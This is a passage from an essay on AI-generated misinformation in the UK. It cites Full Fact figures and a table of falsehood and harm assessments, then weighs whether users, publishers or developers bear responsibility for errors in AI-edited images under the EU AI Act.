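Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, reports that false AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity fact-checks. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that Full Fact suspected AI involvement in at least 27 of its published fact checks in October 2025, up from four in November 2024.

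These figures cover false AI content in general, much of it deliberate, such as scams and political fakes. They also depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine, so they don't show that a quarter of false claims online involve AI, let alone that a quarter of AI pictures are false.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of false AI content from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. People in Britain had seen this content tens of millions of times.

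| Assessment | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Created a substantively false or misleading understanding | 94 | 83.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| Little or no potential for such harm | 66 | 58.9% |

The first two rows add up to 112, and so do the last two, because the researchers assessed falsehood and harm separately. More than half of the items had little potential for specific harm. The other 46 could contribute to outcomes such as violence, financial loss or damage to health. These figures are judgements of potential harm, based on a model of how false information causes harm, not counts of people harmed. The researchers describe the collection as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample.

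AI labels can't address much of the wider problem of misleading content. Gulf Today reports that Full Fact found misleading use of genuine information to be more common than fabrication. A real photograph with a false caption needs no AI label, and a reader who has learned to look for labels may trust the photograph more because it has none.

### Who should answer for an error

One view is that responsibility lies with the user, who chose the tool and knows what the output is for. The user, unlike the developer, can tell whether a picture of white powder is a film prop or police evidence, and often has the original as well. In Westbrook, comparing the two pictures would have revealed the error, and using an ordinary photo editor would have avoided it. If users could always blame the generator, they would have little reason to take either precaution.

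This argument is strong when the user knows about the risk, but the Westbrook police said that none of them knew ChatGPT could change a photograph in this way. Training could help, but EU law has become less demanding on that point. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Since a 2026 amendment, companies only have to take measures to support that understanding. The earlier duty had proved a burden, especially for smaller companies.

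Others hold the publishing organisation responsible, because it turns one person's mistake into something thousands of people believe. It can also check a picture with far less effort than its readers can. If 10,000 readers each took five minutes to verify a picture, they would spend more than 800 hours on a check the publisher could have made once. The publisher may also have the original photograph, which its readers don't have.

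EU law partly follows this reasoning by treating the organisation, not the individual employee, as the deployer. The code of practice also asks publishers of AI text to have a person review it, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Text needs no label if it has been reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but a deep fake needs one even after review. This difference is reasonable because an editor can check a written claim against its source but may have no way of checking a realistic face.

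The case against developers is that they can measure how a system fails before anyone relies on it, and can fix the fault for every user at once. Apple researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 made large changes outside the area the user had asked to edit. A developer with such results could put a specific warning beside the edit button, or offer a mode that leaves the rest of the image unchanged. With only a general warning to be careful, users have to find the errors themselves and don't know where to look.

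No single failure rate fits every use, as developers can fairly point out. An editing tool may be excellent for advertisements but unsuitable for evidence, and its failure rate on hands predicts little about its failure rate on banknotes. Developers should therefore publish separate figures for different tasks, as Meta did for translated insults. Blaming the base model is a weak defence for a company that sells a system built on one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a company modifies another provider's generative system, for example with new training data, and offers it under its own name, it becomes a provider. It may use the original provider's marking technology, but it must show that its own system complies.

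Article 50 divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers, but it doesn't require anyone to publish an error rate or check that a picture is accurate. Laws on consumer protection, medical devices or evidence may do so in particular cases. Where the original still exists, the organisation that publishes an altered picture is best placed to catch the error and has little excuse for not checking. With a covered face there is no original to check, so the developer has the best chance of preventing harm. It can make the system decline the request or clearly label the picture itself to say that the face is invented.
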